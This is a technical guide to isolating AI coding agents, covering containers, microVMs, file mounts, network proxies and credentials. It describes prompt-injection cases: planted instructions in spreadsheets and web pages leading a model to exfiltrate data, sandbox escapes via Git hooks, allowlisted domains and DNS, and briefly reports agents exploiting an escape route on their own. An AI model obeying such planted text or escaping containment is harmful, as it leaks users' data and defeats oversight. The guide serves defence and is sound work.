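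Docker's better argument is that coding agents often need to build and run containers themselves. In an ordinary container, they would need either the host's Docker socket or privileged mode, and both defeat the container's isolation from the host. Claude Code's process sandbox doesn't solve this, because `docker` commands don't work in it and Anthropic suggests running them outside. Docker's microVM contains a separate Docker daemon. A University of Cambridge guide confirms that the agent can use this daemon but not the host's, and that it can't see the host's processes or any files outside the project.

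Docker rejected WebAssembly, a format for running programs inside a restricted runtime such as a browser's. It says that an agent in such a runtime can't install system packages or run arbitrary shell commands. That claim may be too sweeping. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes that run an agent's commands in a Linux sandbox, and one uses WebAssembly. The other two use Apple's container software and QEMU, a program for running virtual machines. Since all three are prototypes, Docker's choice remains more practical for daily work.

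Some tools combine mechanisms. NVIDIA's *What is the best tool for sandboxing an AI coding agent* (2026) describes the company's own OpenShell, which restricts file access with Landlock and system calls with seccomp, and sets up a local Docker gateway. OpenShell fixes the file rules when it creates the sandbox but allows changes to the network rules during a run, which helps when an agent turns out to need another website. The added layers still rely on the kernel that enforces them.

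The table compares the options on a Linux host.

| Boundary | What handles the agent's system calls | Host kernel shared? | Main costs | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The host's kernel, with extra rules | Yes | A few milliseconds for each start; someone must choose the readable files | A coding agent that needs the developer's own tools |
| Container | The host's kernel, with namespaces and seccomp | Yes | About a quarter of a second for each start in one test; an image to build and update | Routine work on other people's code |
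| gVisor | The Sentry, which makes a few calls to the host's kernel | Only through the Sentry | Slower file-heavy work; some programs don't run | Many users' generated code on shared servers |
| MicroVM | A guest kernel | No | Up to hundreds of milliseconds for each start; memory for each guest | Hostile code, or agents that must run their own containers |
| Full virtual machine | A guest kernel | No | A longer start, more memory and disk space; harder to monitor | Desktop agents for non-programmers, or work that needs a complete operating system |

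## Files and tools that cross the boundary

A container or virtual machine limits only the programs that run inside it, and an agent usually consists of several programs. The harness runs the conversation, and its *file tools* read and edit files when the model calls them. *MCP servers* are separate programs that give the model more tools, such as calendar or database access, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. *Hooks* are commands that the harness runs automatically at set points, such as after each edit. A developer can run the model's shell commands in a container while everything else still runs on the host with the user's full rights.

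### Where the harness runs

*The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes* (Chase, 2026) describes the two usual layouts. In one, the harness stays on the host and sends only generated code and shell commands into the container. In the other, the whole agent runs in the container and the user communicates with it from outside.

| Part of the agent | Harness on the host | Whole agent in the container |
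|---|---|---|
| Generated code and shell commands | Container | Container |
| File tools | Host, unless the harness passes their work to the container | Container |
| Local MCP servers | Host | Container |
| Hooks | Host | Container |
| Connection to the model | From the host | From the container, which needs network access and usually an API key |
| Conversation and record of approvals | Host | Container |

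Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* points out that isolation doesn't change what the harness sends to the model, so in both layouts the provider receives every file the agent reads.

When the harness is on the host, where the file tools run depends on the software. In Deep Agents, LangChain's toolkit for building agents, all the sandboxed file tools are built from one function that runs a shell command in the sandbox, so they can reach only the sandbox's files. Strands Agents, another toolkit, automatically adds a sandboxed shell and file editor, but skips either one if the developer has already registered a tool with the same name. This lets developers substitute a stricter tool, but it also means that some tools may not use the sandbox.

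Claude Code's built-in file tools run on the host, outside the shell sandbox, so the settings that hid Ada's home directory from sandboxed commands don't stop the Read tool from opening her login keys. Anthropic adds that the list of websites allowed for shell commands doesn't limit WebFetch, the tool that retrieves web pages. Ada needs to deny access in the permission rules too. The University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code also warns that a control on shell commands doesn't automatically cover the file tools, or vice versa.

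Local MCP servers and hooks leave a larger gap than the Read tool, which can only read, because they run as separate processes that can do anything the user can. Anthropic therefore considers the shell sandbox insufficient for unattended runs. It recommends putting all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's *sandbox runtime*, which applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to the entire process and doesn't need Docker.

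When everything is in the container, generated code runs alongside the harness and may be able to read the harness's API key or alter its record of what the user approved. According to LangChain, developers must also set up a way to exchange messages with the agent and rebuild the image whenever they update it. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* describes this layout as convenient for prototypes, but explains that running the harness separately can keep approvals, audit logs and recovery data out of the sandbox.

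A harness on the host also keeps the conversation if the sandbox crashes, but each command takes slightly longer when the sandbox is on another computer. Sometimes the software determines where the harness runs. In version 1.13 of smolagents, a single agent could call the model from the developer's machine and send only code to the sandbox. If one agent directed others, Hugging Face had developers run the whole program in the sandbox, along with its access token, because the code there also had to call the model.

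Someone who writes their own harness can keep it on the host and give it a few narrow tools. A ready-made coding agent may start hooks and MCP servers that the user has never looked at, so it is easier to put the whole agent inside the container.

### A locked container and an e-mail tool

Suppose Ada wants the figures from a supplier's spreadsheets and a summary e-mailed to her colleague Ben. Her harness runs on the host and sends the model's code into a container that has no network access and can only read the spreadsheets. She also gives the model two tools, `write_file` and `send_email`. Both are functions in the harness, so they run on the host under her account, and `send_email` uses her logged-in mail program.

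In one spreadsheet, someone has planted a request to send the figures to an outside address. The run goes wrong in three steps:

1. Code in the container opens the spreadsheets and prints their contents. The harness adds this text, including the planted request, to the conversation.
2. The model follows the request and returns a `send_email` call with the outside address and the figures.
3. The harness carries out the call, and Ada's mail program sends the message.

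The container worked correctly and never opened a network connection. Code inside it printed the figures, which is the normal way for code to return results, and a program on the host sent them on. A `write_file` call could also replace Ada's shell start-up file, because `write_file` runs on the host, where the container's restrictions don't apply.

If Ada moved `send_email` into the container, a misled model could still send the same message, because she would have to supply the network connection and mail password that the tool needs to work.

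A better solution is to make the tool less powerful. Ada could replace `send_email` with `send_summary`, which accepts only the text and always sends it to Ben. A misled model could still send him a wrong summary, but it couldn't choose another recipient. She could also restrict `write_file` to plain file names in one output folder. Requiring Ada's approval works better for a tool like `send_email` than for shell commands, because she would see a single message with its actual recipient and text rather than dozens of commands.

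LangChain recommends host-side tools for services that require a password, because they let the model use the service without seeing the password. The model then can't leak the password, but it can still misuse the service, so the tool still needs narrow limits.

Hosted sandboxes have the same weakness. When OpenAI runs the sandbox for a developer, the developer's own application still handles function tools such as Ada's `send_email`. Claude Code can also operate applications by controlling the screen. Anthropic notes that Claude Code then uses the person's actual desktop, although each application requires permission.

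### Read-only inputs, working copies and project mounts

The three common ways to give an agent access to the files it works on differ in how easily a mistake can affect the originals.

*Read-only inputs* are the safest option for the original files, but many programs expect to write next to their source files. A compiler may save its output there, and a test program may save a report, so the container needs a separate writable folder. Read-only access also doesn't protect secrets, since the agent can still read every file in the folder, including a forgotten `.env`.

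A *writable scratch copy* lets the agent edit, build and delete freely while the original stays out of reach. For a project under version control, Ada can make one with Git:

```
git clone --no-hardlinks /home/ada/project /home/ada/agent-copy
```

`git clone` copies only committed files, so a `.env` file that was never committed stays behind. If someone committed the file and later deleted it, the clone still contains it in the project's history. To save space, a local clone normally shares some stored files with the original repository, so damage to those files would affect both. The `--no-hardlinks` option makes Git copy them instead.

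A scratch copy takes time and disk space, and it leaves out any work Ada hasn't committed. If she keeps editing the original while the agent works, she must later merge two sets of changes. Toolkits for remote sandboxes usually offer a similar way to copy files. OpenAI's lets the developer list the files and repositories to put in a new workspace, and LangChain's has separate functions to upload files before a run and download them afterwards.

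A *writable project mount* is the most convenient option, because the agent's edits appear immediately in Ada's editor and she has nothing to merge. But the agent's bad edits and deletions also affect her real project immediately. Version control can undo changes to committed files, but the mount usually includes the `.git` folder that holds the history, so the agent can damage that too. Ada needs another copy of the repository that the agent can't change.

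Some tools create a writable mount without the user asking for one. The older of AG2's two packages saves the model's code as `script.py` in a working directory and mounts that directory in the container. By default, AG2 deletes the container after use but keeps the working directory, so anything the code saved there remains on the host. A developer who chooses a project folder as the working directory exposes the whole project. AG2 can create a temporary directory instead, which is a better choice for untrusted code.

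Read-only inputs and one empty, writable output folder suit many tasks. The agent can then deliver a report or proposed changes without any access to the original files.

### Files that take effect later

A program gets its permissions from the account that starts it, not from whoever wrote it, so a file that was harmless in the container can do damage when a program on the host runs it.

Git hooks can carry hostile code from a container to the main machine. Git can automatically run scripts from a project's `.git/hooks` folder, such as when someone commits a change. Suppose Ada mounts her project as writable in a container without network access, and a hostile package adds a script to that folder. The script can't send anything out from the container, but it remains in her project after she deletes the container. When she next commits a change on her main machine, Git runs the script under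 her account, with access to her keys and the internet.

Several other kinds of file carry the same risk:

- **Editor settings** can define commands to run or choose which Python interpreter the editor starts.
- **Build and test files** contain code that runs when the user builds or tests the project.
- **Virtual environments** may contain an interpreter or package that a hostile process has altered.
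- **Agent settings** can define hooks and MCP servers, which a harness may start outside its sandbox the next time the user opens the project.

In July 2026, The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported seven findings by Pillar Security in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Many involved files that trusted programs on the host later acted on. Cursor and OpenAI released fixes, while Google judged the two Antigravity findings hard to exploit and did not patch them. Pillar disputes that judgement, arguing that the attacks depend on a developer trusting a poisoned repository, which is an everyday risk with coding agents.

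Harnesses can block writes to some of these files. Claude Code's sandbox protects its own settings, the `.vscode` and `.idea` editor folders, shell start-up files, and Git's hooks and configuration, even within folders that shell commands may change. This protection can cause ordinary work to fail, for example when Git needs to replace a protected file during a merge, and Anthropic offers no way to exempt a single path. NVIDIA says that only the user should edit agent configuration files, by hand, and warns that a harmful hook setting in a shared repository can affect everyone who clones it.

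On Linux, the protection doesn't cover a repository that the agent downloads during the session, because Anthropic's sandbox runtime lists the protected files when it starts. On macOS, the runtime checks each write as it happens, so it covers these repositories too. Anthropic advises that, after an unattended run, users review the folders they left writable and, on Linux, anything the session created.

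Exempting one command from the sandbox can also let an agent cross the boundary. Docker commands don't work in Claude Code's sandbox, so a developer may allow `docker compose`, which starts containers described in a project file, to run outside it. The agent can edit that file, and Anthropic warns that it can then run what it wrote there with the user's full access.

No list of protected files can cover everything, because a coding agent must be able to write source code, and source code is meant to be run. Ada should run the agent's tests in the container too, and review the changes before running any of the code on her main machine.

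### Taking the results out

The safest way to bring work back is to move as little as possible and check it before any host program uses it.

1. **Export named files.** Ada decides before the run what she expects to get back, such as `report.csv` and `change.patch`, and copies only those. She should check that they are ordinary files and not symbolic links. In a shared output folder, a link created in the container can point to a location on the host, so `report.csv` could actually lead to her private key. If she attached it to an e-mail, she would send the key.

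2. **Review the differences.** For code, Ada can have the container produce a *patch*, a text file that lists every added and removed line. It should compare the finished work with the commit the agent started from and include any new files. She opens the patch as a single file, because opening the agent's whole folder in an editor could load settings from it. She then runs these commands in her own copy of the project:

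   ```
   git apply --numstat --summary /home/ada/outbox/change.patch
   git apply --check /home/ada/outbox/change.patch
   git apply /home/ada/outbox/change.patch
   ```

The first command shows which files the patch affects, including new files and files that it makes executable, without changing anything. The second checks whether the patch fits the current project, and the third applies it. Git applies exactly the text Ada has read. It also won't apply changes to the `.git` folder, so the hidden hook from the earlier example would stay behind. A patch can include binary files, which Ada should normally reject because she can't read them.

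3. **Treat executable and configuration files as untrusted.** Ada should look closely at scripts, build files, and editor or agent settings, and reject any change that the task didn't require. Documents need some care too. A spreadsheet can contain macros, and a web page can run scripts in her browser. Even plain text can mislead another agent that reads it later. LangChain recommends treating everything produced in a sandbox as untrusted input.

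4. **Rebuild the virtual environment.** Ada shouldn't copy `.venv` back. She should create a new environment from a requirements file, the list of packages a project needs, after checking it herself. Each name should belong to a package she meant to use, with a fixed version. She should also look for lines that aren't package names, because a requirements file can tell pip to download from a different package index or web address.

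5. **Delete the container.** This removes installed packages, background programs and leftover copies of private files. The command `docker rm --volumes` also removes unnamed storage that Docker created for the container, but it leaves named volumes and mounted host folders, which Ada has to clear separately. A script may appear to do this without actually doing it. In version 1.13 of its guide, Hugging Face warned developers not to leave unused containers behind, but the clean-up function in its example only stopped the container.

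Steps 2 and 4 don't apply to a one-page summary, and the other steps take about a minute. Reading the patch for a large code change may take longer than the agent's run. A developer who skips that review is trusting the agent's code, even if the container worked as intended.

### Throwaway and persistent containers

A *throwaway* container lasts for one task, while a *persistent* one is kept for later tasks. Persistent containers save time because packages, downloaded repositories and half-finished work are already there. They also keep anything a hostile package changed, and the next task may bring in private files that the first task didn't have.

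By default, LangChain gives each conversation its own sandbox, which remains available for follow-up requests. Developers can instead share one sandbox across all conversations with the same assistant, so that files from one conversation are still there in the next. If the assistant serves several people, this could expose one person's files to code from another person's conversation. LangChain suggests expiry times, periodic resets or clean-up code for shared sandboxes, mainly to stop them from filling up. NVIDIA also recommends managing a sandbox's lifetime for security, because code and secrets otherwise build up in it.

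A new run with OpenAI's toolkit may reuse an existing workspace. The toolkit first uses any live session the developer has supplied. If there is none, it looks for saved state from an interrupted run, then for session state supplied separately. It creates a fresh session only if it finds none of these, so a developer who wants a clean start has to make sure the program doesn't pass in an old session or saved state.

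Developers can avoid much of the set-up time without keeping old containers by installing known packages in an image once, or by saving a *snapshot*, a copy of a workspace's files used to start new ones. They should take the snapshot before the agent reads any untrusted content, because a later one may include a harmful file, which would then be in every workspace started from it.

After a suspicious run, it makes sense for Ada to delay deleting the container. Stopping it ends its processes but keeps its files, unless she started it with `--rm`. She can then use `docker diff` to list the files that the run added, changed or deleted in the container's own file system. The list doesn't include mounted folders, so she has to check those separately.

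## Network access and credentials

Copying back only a reviewed patch controls which files leave a container, but data can also leave over the network while the agent is working. Without escaping the container, a misled agent can send out anything Ada put in it and use any key it finds there to change things on other computers. For example, it could use her token to delete a branch on GitHub, and deleting the container wouldn't restore the branch.

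### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three abilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The last can be easy to overlook, because an agent can send data out just by loading an image from the attacker's server or giving the user a link to click.

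Suppose Ada wants to compare her company's unpublished price list with the prices on a competitor's website. She gives her agent a container with the price list and open network access. One page on the site contains a hidden instruction to send the list. The model follows it, and code in the container uploads the file. Ada could have prevented the theft by taking away any one of three abilities: reading private data, reading untrusted content, or sending data out.

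| What Ada removes | How she sets up the run | What the hidden line can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The agent collects the competitor's prices without seeing her list, and she compares the two herself | Falsify the collected prices |
| Untrusted content | She types the competitor's prices into a table, and the agent sees only that table and her list | Nothing, because the agent never reads it |
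| Outward communication | She downloads the pages beforehand, and the agent compares them with her list in a container without a network | Falsify the comparison, or damage files the container can write to |

The last row assumes that the agent has no tool on the host that can send data, such as the `send_email` function that defeated Ada's locked container.

The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that reads untrusted content and can write to a database may still damage the database, even if the agent has no access to secrets.

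A single tool can supply all three abilities. Willison cites GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone can write, access private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed what it had read. He lists similar attacks on more than a dozen products, and says the vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route attackers used to get data out. People who combine tools themselves have to block that route themselves.

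### No network

Turning the network off is the simplest choice, because there is no list to maintain and no filter that could be flawed. It suits data analysis, file conversion and many software tests, as long as the image already contains the necessary packages. A program that needs the network stops with a connection error, so Ada can see what is missing. Some of these errors don't matter, such as those from a failed update check.

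Network limits also depend on file limits. Anthropic warns that an agent without file restrictions could easily escape its sandbox and gain network access. For instance, a program that can edit Ada's shell start-up file can add a command that sends the data the next time she opens a terminal.

### How a proxy enforces an allowlist

Some tasks need a few websites. Ada can then let the container connect only through a *proxy*, a program outside the container that makes connections on its behalf and refuses any destination that isn't on an allowlist. When a program in the container wants to open an encrypted connection to `example.com`, this happens:

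1. The program asks the proxy to connect it to `example.com` on port 443. The proxy can read this request.
2. The proxy looks for `example.com` on its list. If the name is there, the proxy finds the site's address and opens the connection. Otherwise it returns an error.
3. The program and the website agree on encryption keys over that connection. From then on, the proxy copies encrypted data in both directions without being able to read it.

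The container must have no other way out. Many people only set an environment variable that tells programs to use the proxy, but a hostile program can ignore the variable and connect directly. With Docker, Ada can create a network that has no route to the outside:

```
docker network create --internal agent-net
```

She attaches the agent's container to this network only, and the proxy's container to both this network and an ordinary one. The agent's container may still be able to reach services on the host through the network's gateway address, so she should check what is listening there.

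Claude Code's sandbox uses the same principle. According to Anthropic, sandboxed commands can reach the internet only through a socket connected to a proxy outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, when Claude Code prompts for access to a new website, the user can refuse it, allow it once or allow it permanently. Allowing it once is better than allowing it permanently, because permanent access also applies to later tasks that may involve more sensitive files.

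This proxy allows or blocks each connection based on the hostname the program gives it, and doesn't inspect the encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may therefore be able to reach hosts outside the list. This can happen when a permitted site and a forbidden one share a provider's servers.

For stronger control, Ada can use a proxy that decrypts the traffic, checks it and encrypts it again. She has to install the proxy's certificate in the container so that programs accept it. The proxy can then permit particular pages on a site, or allow downloads and refuse uploads. But it can also read every password that passes through it, and programs that accept only one certificate will stop working. A rule against uploads still lets small amounts of data out, because a program can put data in the web address of a download request.

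### When a permitted website is the way out

Claude Cowork's allowlist included `api.anthropic.com`, because the product can't work without Anthropic's model service. An outside report to Anthropic showed how this could expose a user's files. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Following those instructions, Claude read other files in the folder and uploaded them to Anthropic's service with that key. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the allowlist, and the files ended up in the attacker's account.

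Anthropic concluded that each entry on an allowlist grants every function at that address, including file uploads to other people's accounts. It fixed the problem with another proxy, inside the virtual machine, that reads requests to the service and passes only those with the machine's own session token. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. It has to be inside the virtual machine because the servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's, but a program that took over the guest kernel could probably tamper with it there.

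GitHub is harder to restrict because developers need it to download code, and anyone with an account can upload to it. Anthropic names `github.com` as an example of a domain too broad to allow without risk. The Nx malware, for example, used its victims' logged-in GitHub sessions to upload their secrets to new public repositories in their own accounts, according to *手元のAIエージェントを乗っ取る「AI遠隔操作」の手口 開発環境を守る5つの対策*, a Japanese article on the attack from @IT. An allowlist that included GitHub would have let this through, and so would a stricter filter that allowed uploads only to the user's own account.

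Package registries raise the same problem, and a coding agent often can't work without them because it may discover halfway through a task that it needs another library. Anyone with an account can also upload packages to a registry. Whether a hostname filter can allow downloads but block uploads depends on the registry. PyPI takes uploads at `upload.pypi.org`, so Ada can block them by allowing only the exact names `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org`. If she allows every name that ends in `pypi.org`, she also allows uploads. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, uses the same hostname for downloads and uploads, so blocking only uploads requires a proxy that can read the requests.

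Packages from a registry can also contain hostile code. Ada can reduce both risks by installing the packages while she builds the image, before her private files are present. A company can instead run a *mirror*, its own server with copies of approved packages, and let the agent contact only that server.

The mirror then needs to be secured as carefully as the proxy. If it fetches missing packages on request, it has internet access that the agent lacks, and the agent could exploit a flaw in it to get out. Agents may look for such routes without an attacker's help. Docker's *17,600 Actions* reports that OpenAI's agents found and exploited a route on their own in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

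An allowlist works best when Ada writes it for one task and keeps it short. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*, a summary of advice from Docker, warns that a long allowlist is closer to open access than it looks.

### Flaws in the filters themselves

A short list helps only if the filter applies it to all traffic. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (June 2026) described a flaw in Docker Sandboxes, rated Medium. The allowlist covered web traffic but not *DNS*, the system that translates website names into addresses, so a program could look up any name. A lookup passes the name to servers that an attacker may control, so a program could leak data by putting it in the name. By August, Docker's release notes described lookups as following the network policy.

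Vercel Sandbox, a hosted service for running code, had a flaw that is harder to fix. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that researchers at AIR, an AI security company, could make an approved server pass data to an unapproved one while the approved server checked a digital certificate. The sandbox never contacted the attacker's server, so its filter detected only permitted traffic.

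AIR had found no sign that anyone had used the flaw, but couldn't rule it out. Its co-founder told Smalley that Vercel needed time and didn't yet know how it would fix the problem. Vercel had not responded to the reporter when the article appeared on 13 October, so this account comes only from AIR, which sells protection against such failures. The difficulty is still real, because a filter around the sandbox controls the first connection but can't control what an approved server does next.

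### Open access

Open network access makes sense when the agent may need to visit sites that can't be predicted, such as when it is researching an unfamiliar subject, and the container holds nothing worth stealing. Ada can give the agent an empty folder, only the credentials needed to reach the model, and a question she wouldn't mind a stranger reading. Ordinary Docker containers have this access by default.

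The user's own network still needs protection, so the user should block the agent's access to private network addresses or run it on a rented server. A misled agent could also send spam or attack other people's computers from the user's internet connection. Limiting the agent to a list of approved websites would mostly prevent this.

### Giving the agent no key, or a weak one

It is safest to keep credentials away from the agent. Docker's *Highlights from AWS re:Invent* argues that an agent needs only the key for its model provider and that all other keys belong with the tools around it. If the harness stays on the host, the container doesn't need the model provider's key either.

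Keys can get into a sandbox by accident. Docker added SSH access to its sandboxes on 24 July 2026, and by default connections copied variables such as `OPENAI_API_KEY` and `GH_TOKEN` from the user's terminal. Docker corrected this five days later. Daytona (2026), which hosts sandboxes, disclosed that some of its sandboxes exposed a credential with all the permissions of the account that launched the sandbox. Daytona fixed this in under five hours by removing the credential at its proxy. Before a run, Ada can list the container's environment variables and search its files for keys.

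If the agent does need a key, Ada can limit what the key permits and how long it works. According to Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026), Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 container images with decoy keys for Amazon's cloud, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the first round, strangers' bots used more than half of the Amazon keys within a minute and all of them within 15 minutes. Making the keys expire after an hour would not have prevented this.

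Bots tested the OpenAI keys soon after publication and then left them alone for weeks. About a month after the last image appeared, someone used one key for 143 requests in less than a day and emptied the account. A one-day expiry would have prevented this. The researchers gave some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys restricted permissions, and nobody used those to run a model.

These keys were on public registries that bots watch constantly, so the timings don't measure how fast a thief would use a key taken from an agent. Still, they show that Ada can't count on noticing a theft and cancelling the key in time. Narrow permissions limit what a thief can do as soon as the key is stolen, while a short lifetime mainly helps if the thief waits to use it.

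### Two GitHub tokens compared

Suppose Ada's agent has to read the code in `ada/shop`, one of her private repositories, to find a bug, and it runs in a container that can reach GitHub. She already has a "classic" personal access token, GitHub's older type, with the `repo` permission that many tools ask for. She could instead create a *fine-grained* token that can only read the contents of `ada/shop` and expires the next day. The table shows what a misled agent, or a thief with the token, could do with each.

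| Action | Personal token with `repo` permission | Read-only token for `ada/shop` |
|---|---|---|
| Download the code in `ada/shop` | Yes | Yes |
| Read her other private repositories | Yes | No |
| Change code or delete branches | Yes, wherever she can | No |
| Create a public repository in her account and upload files to it | Yes | No |
| Make a private repository public | Yes, where she has administrator rights | No |
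| Use the token next week | Yes, unless it has expired or she has revoked it | No |

If the agent has Ada's personal token, one bad run could make her private repositories public, as the Nx attackers did to their victims. The read-only token limits the damage on GitHub to a stranger getting a copy of `ada/shop`, which may still be serious if the code is valuable.

The agent can't upload its bug fix with the read-only token, but it can write a patch for Ada to review and upload. She can also avoid the token by cloning the repository before the run and giving the agent the copy. A token is useful mainly for long runs in which the agent needs to fetch other people's changes.

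Narrow tokens would also have helped with GitHub's MCP server. If an agent answers public issues using a token that only gives access to one public repository, it has no private code to leak, and a malicious issue could at worst damage that repository.

### Keeping the key outside the sandbox

A proxy can also hold the real key, so the program in the sandbox sends its requests with a placeholder. The proxy checks where each request is going and, if it is approved, replaces the placeholder with the key and forwards the request. A stolen placeholder is useless elsewhere. The proxy must be able to read the requests, not only check hostnames.

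NVIDIA's *How do I keep an AI coding agent from leaking* describes this arrangement for model keys in the company's NemoClaw product. The agent contacts only a local address, and software on the host adds the provider's key. The hosted version of Claude Code does something similar for Git. Inside the sandbox, Git has a credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. The proxy checks each Git operation, including whether it uploads to the permitted branch, and only then adds the real GitHub token.

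That check is important because keeping a key outside stops code from stealing it but not from misusing it. Docker's sandboxes can let programs inside use the host's SSH keys for tasks such as `git push` without revealing the key files. @IT notes that hostile code can't copy such a key but can use it while the sandbox is running. Likewise, a proxy that adds a powerful token to every GitHub request would let a misled agent delete branches. Ada should therefore also give the proxy a token with limited permissions.

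The proxy must also tie each key to its destination. Docker Sandboxes failed to do this from version 0.43.0 until Docker released 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026, according to PCQuest. When a user approved a *kit*, an add-on package that sets up agents and tools in a sandbox, Docker recorded which web addresses could receive the key. IT之家's Chinese news article *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* explains that on later runs, Docker checked only that the user had approved the service, such as OpenAI or GitHub, and ignored the address. If an update to the kit changed the address to an attacker's server, the proxy sent the real key there without asking the user.

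The flaw affected 13 services. Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found it and demonstrated it with a test key for Anthropic's service. PCQuest says the findings don't confirm widespread exploitation. Version 0.55.0 sends a key only to addresses the user has approved for it, and treats an approval without an address as missing. In a related change earlier that month, version 0.51.0 stopped Docker's proxy from filling in custom secrets that have no destination listed. Anyone who used third-party kits with an affected version should upgrade and replace the keys those kits could use.

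The microVM worked throughout, and so did the rule that kept keys out of it. The program trusted with the keys gave them away.

Logs may not show this kind of loss. According to IT之家, Docker's log recorded an allowed connection but not that the proxy had added a key to it. Daytona says that use of its exposed credential would have looked like normal activity, and Anthropic makes the same point about agents misled by a tool's output. If each run has its own key, Ada can tell which run made a request and cancel that key without disturbing anything else. Claude Cowork, for example, gives each session its own token with reduced permissions and keeps the user's main credentials on the host.

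### Splitting a task into stages

Some tasks seem to need all three parts of the trifecta, but often not at the same time. Ada can divide her price comparison into stages, with a new container for each:

1. **Download.** An ordinary program without a language model fetches a fixed list of pages. It has network access but no private files or keys. Since it doesn't interpret the text, a hidden instruction has no effect on it.
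2. **Read.** An agent reads the downloaded pages and extracts the prices. It has no network access, no private data and no tools on the host that could send anything.
3. **Compare.** A program combines the extracted prices with Ada's price list, again without a network.

The connection between reading and comparing needs the most care. If the reading agent writes a free-form summary, a planted instruction can pass through the summary to any model that reads it later. Ada should ask for records in a fixed form instead:

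```json
{"product": "A-104", "price": 18.50, "currency": "EUR"}
```

A short program outside the container checks each record before it reaches the next stage. The product code must be on Ada's list, the price must be a number within a plausible range, and the currency must be one she expects. The program rejects any record with an extra field. A hostile page can still cause a false price, but it can't pass a sentence to the comparison stage.

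Anthropic describes a similar design in which sub-agents read untrusted content and return structured facts to the main agent. It warns that the main agent may trust these results more than a raw web page because they come from its own system, which gives attackers a new way to attack. The main agent should trust a record from the reading stage no more than the page it came from.

Splitting is harder when each step depends on what the agent has just read, as in open-ended web research. The reading agent then needs the network, so Ada has to keep private data out of that stage. Software projects often fall in between. An agent can work offline with installed packages and stop when it needs another one. Ada then checks the name and adds the package to the image before the next run. This is slow if it happens ten times in an afternoon, and a filtered connection to a package mirror may then be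 more realistic.

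## Choosing a setting and testing it before a run

Few jobs need as many precautions as Ada's price comparison, which combined private data with strangers' web pages. She can choose a setting for most jobs by answering four questions in this order:

1. Who wrote the content? Ada counts everything the run will read or execute, including packages it may install and pages it may look up. If she or people she trusts wrote all of it, the main danger is the agent's own mistakes. Her main machine is then good enough, as long as she has a backup that the agent can't alter.
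2. Which tools does the agent have? A model without tools can only return text, so it doesn't need a container. If the agent can run commands or generated code, they should run in a container or something stronger.
3. What data and keys does the run need? Ada puts only those inside. If the run would combine private data with untrusted content, she turns off the network or splits the job into stages.
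4. Who else uses the host? If an escape would expose other people's files or programs, an ordinary container is too weak, and she needs gVisor or a microVM.

Tools that run on the model provider's servers are easy to forget when listing the agent's tools. *Isolation Levels*, the documentation for a system that the nonprofit METR uses to test AI models, warns that a sandbox's network rules don't govern a provider's web search or code execution. It advises treating such a tool as network access. If Ada's agent analyses private figures in a container without a network but can use the provider's web-fetch tool, a misled model can put the figures in the address of a page it requests.

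The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a similar scheme when it tests models for dangerous capabilities. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a protocol that rates isolation by the tools the model may use, the protection of the host, and access to the network. The protocol has no separate rating for data, probably because AISI's testers decide what goes into each test environment. On a developer's computer, files and keys are often the most valuable things an agent can reach, so they need a separate question.

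### Four cases

| Job | Content | Tools | Data and keys | Others on the host | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a stranger's PDF | One document | None | The PDF | Nobody | Main machine |
| Analyse a downloaded data set | Data from strangers | Generated Python | The data set | Nobody | Container without a network |
| Fix a bug in an unknown repository | Strangers' code and packages | Shell, files, network | A copy of the code, access to the model | Nobody | Whole agent in a container with a short allowlist, or in a microVM |
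| Run code for many customers | Code and files from many strangers | Whatever the code can do | Each customer's files | Every other customer | A separate microVM or gVisor sandbox for each customer |

For the PDF, the harness extracts the text, sends it to the model and displays the summary. A planted instruction can make the summary wrong, but it can't cause a command to run. Ada should display the summary as plain text so that it can't load an image from an attacker's server. She should also keep her PDF program up to date, since a flaw in it could let the file run code under her account before any text reaches the model. If she suspects that someone is targeting her, she can extract the text in a container.

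The data set analysis needs a container because the harness runs Python that the model writes. A column of customer comments may contain planted instructions, and some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can run code when a program loads them. The analysis doesn't need the network, so Ada can use the restrictive Docker command from earlier. A microVM would also protect her from kernel flaws, but that matters less when the container holds only public data and the host has no other users.

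*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends running generated code in a throwaway container. The system creates the container from a minimal image, copies in the code, runs it, collects the output and destroys the container. Ada still has to turn off the container's network access with `--network none`. The paper's claim that this process leaves the host's files, network and processes unaffected is too optimistic about the network.

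If a repository is unknown, the whole agent should run inside the container, along with any hooks and MCP servers that the project defines. Anthropic requires this when Claude Code is started with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which turns off nearly all approval prompts. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code won't start with that option as root, so the container needs a non-root account. Ada gives the agent a clone of the code but not her GitHub token, and allows connections only to the model provider and a package mirror.

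For Docker Sandboxes, which run each session in a microVM, a University of Cambridge guide suggests the "Balanced" network profile, which allows common development services and blocks everything else. This is reasonable for public code, but some of the allowed services may accept uploads, so private code needs a shorter list. The guide also shows how to add a second project as read-only by adding `:ro` after its path. A microVM is the better choice if the repository's author may be hostile or the project has to build its own containers.

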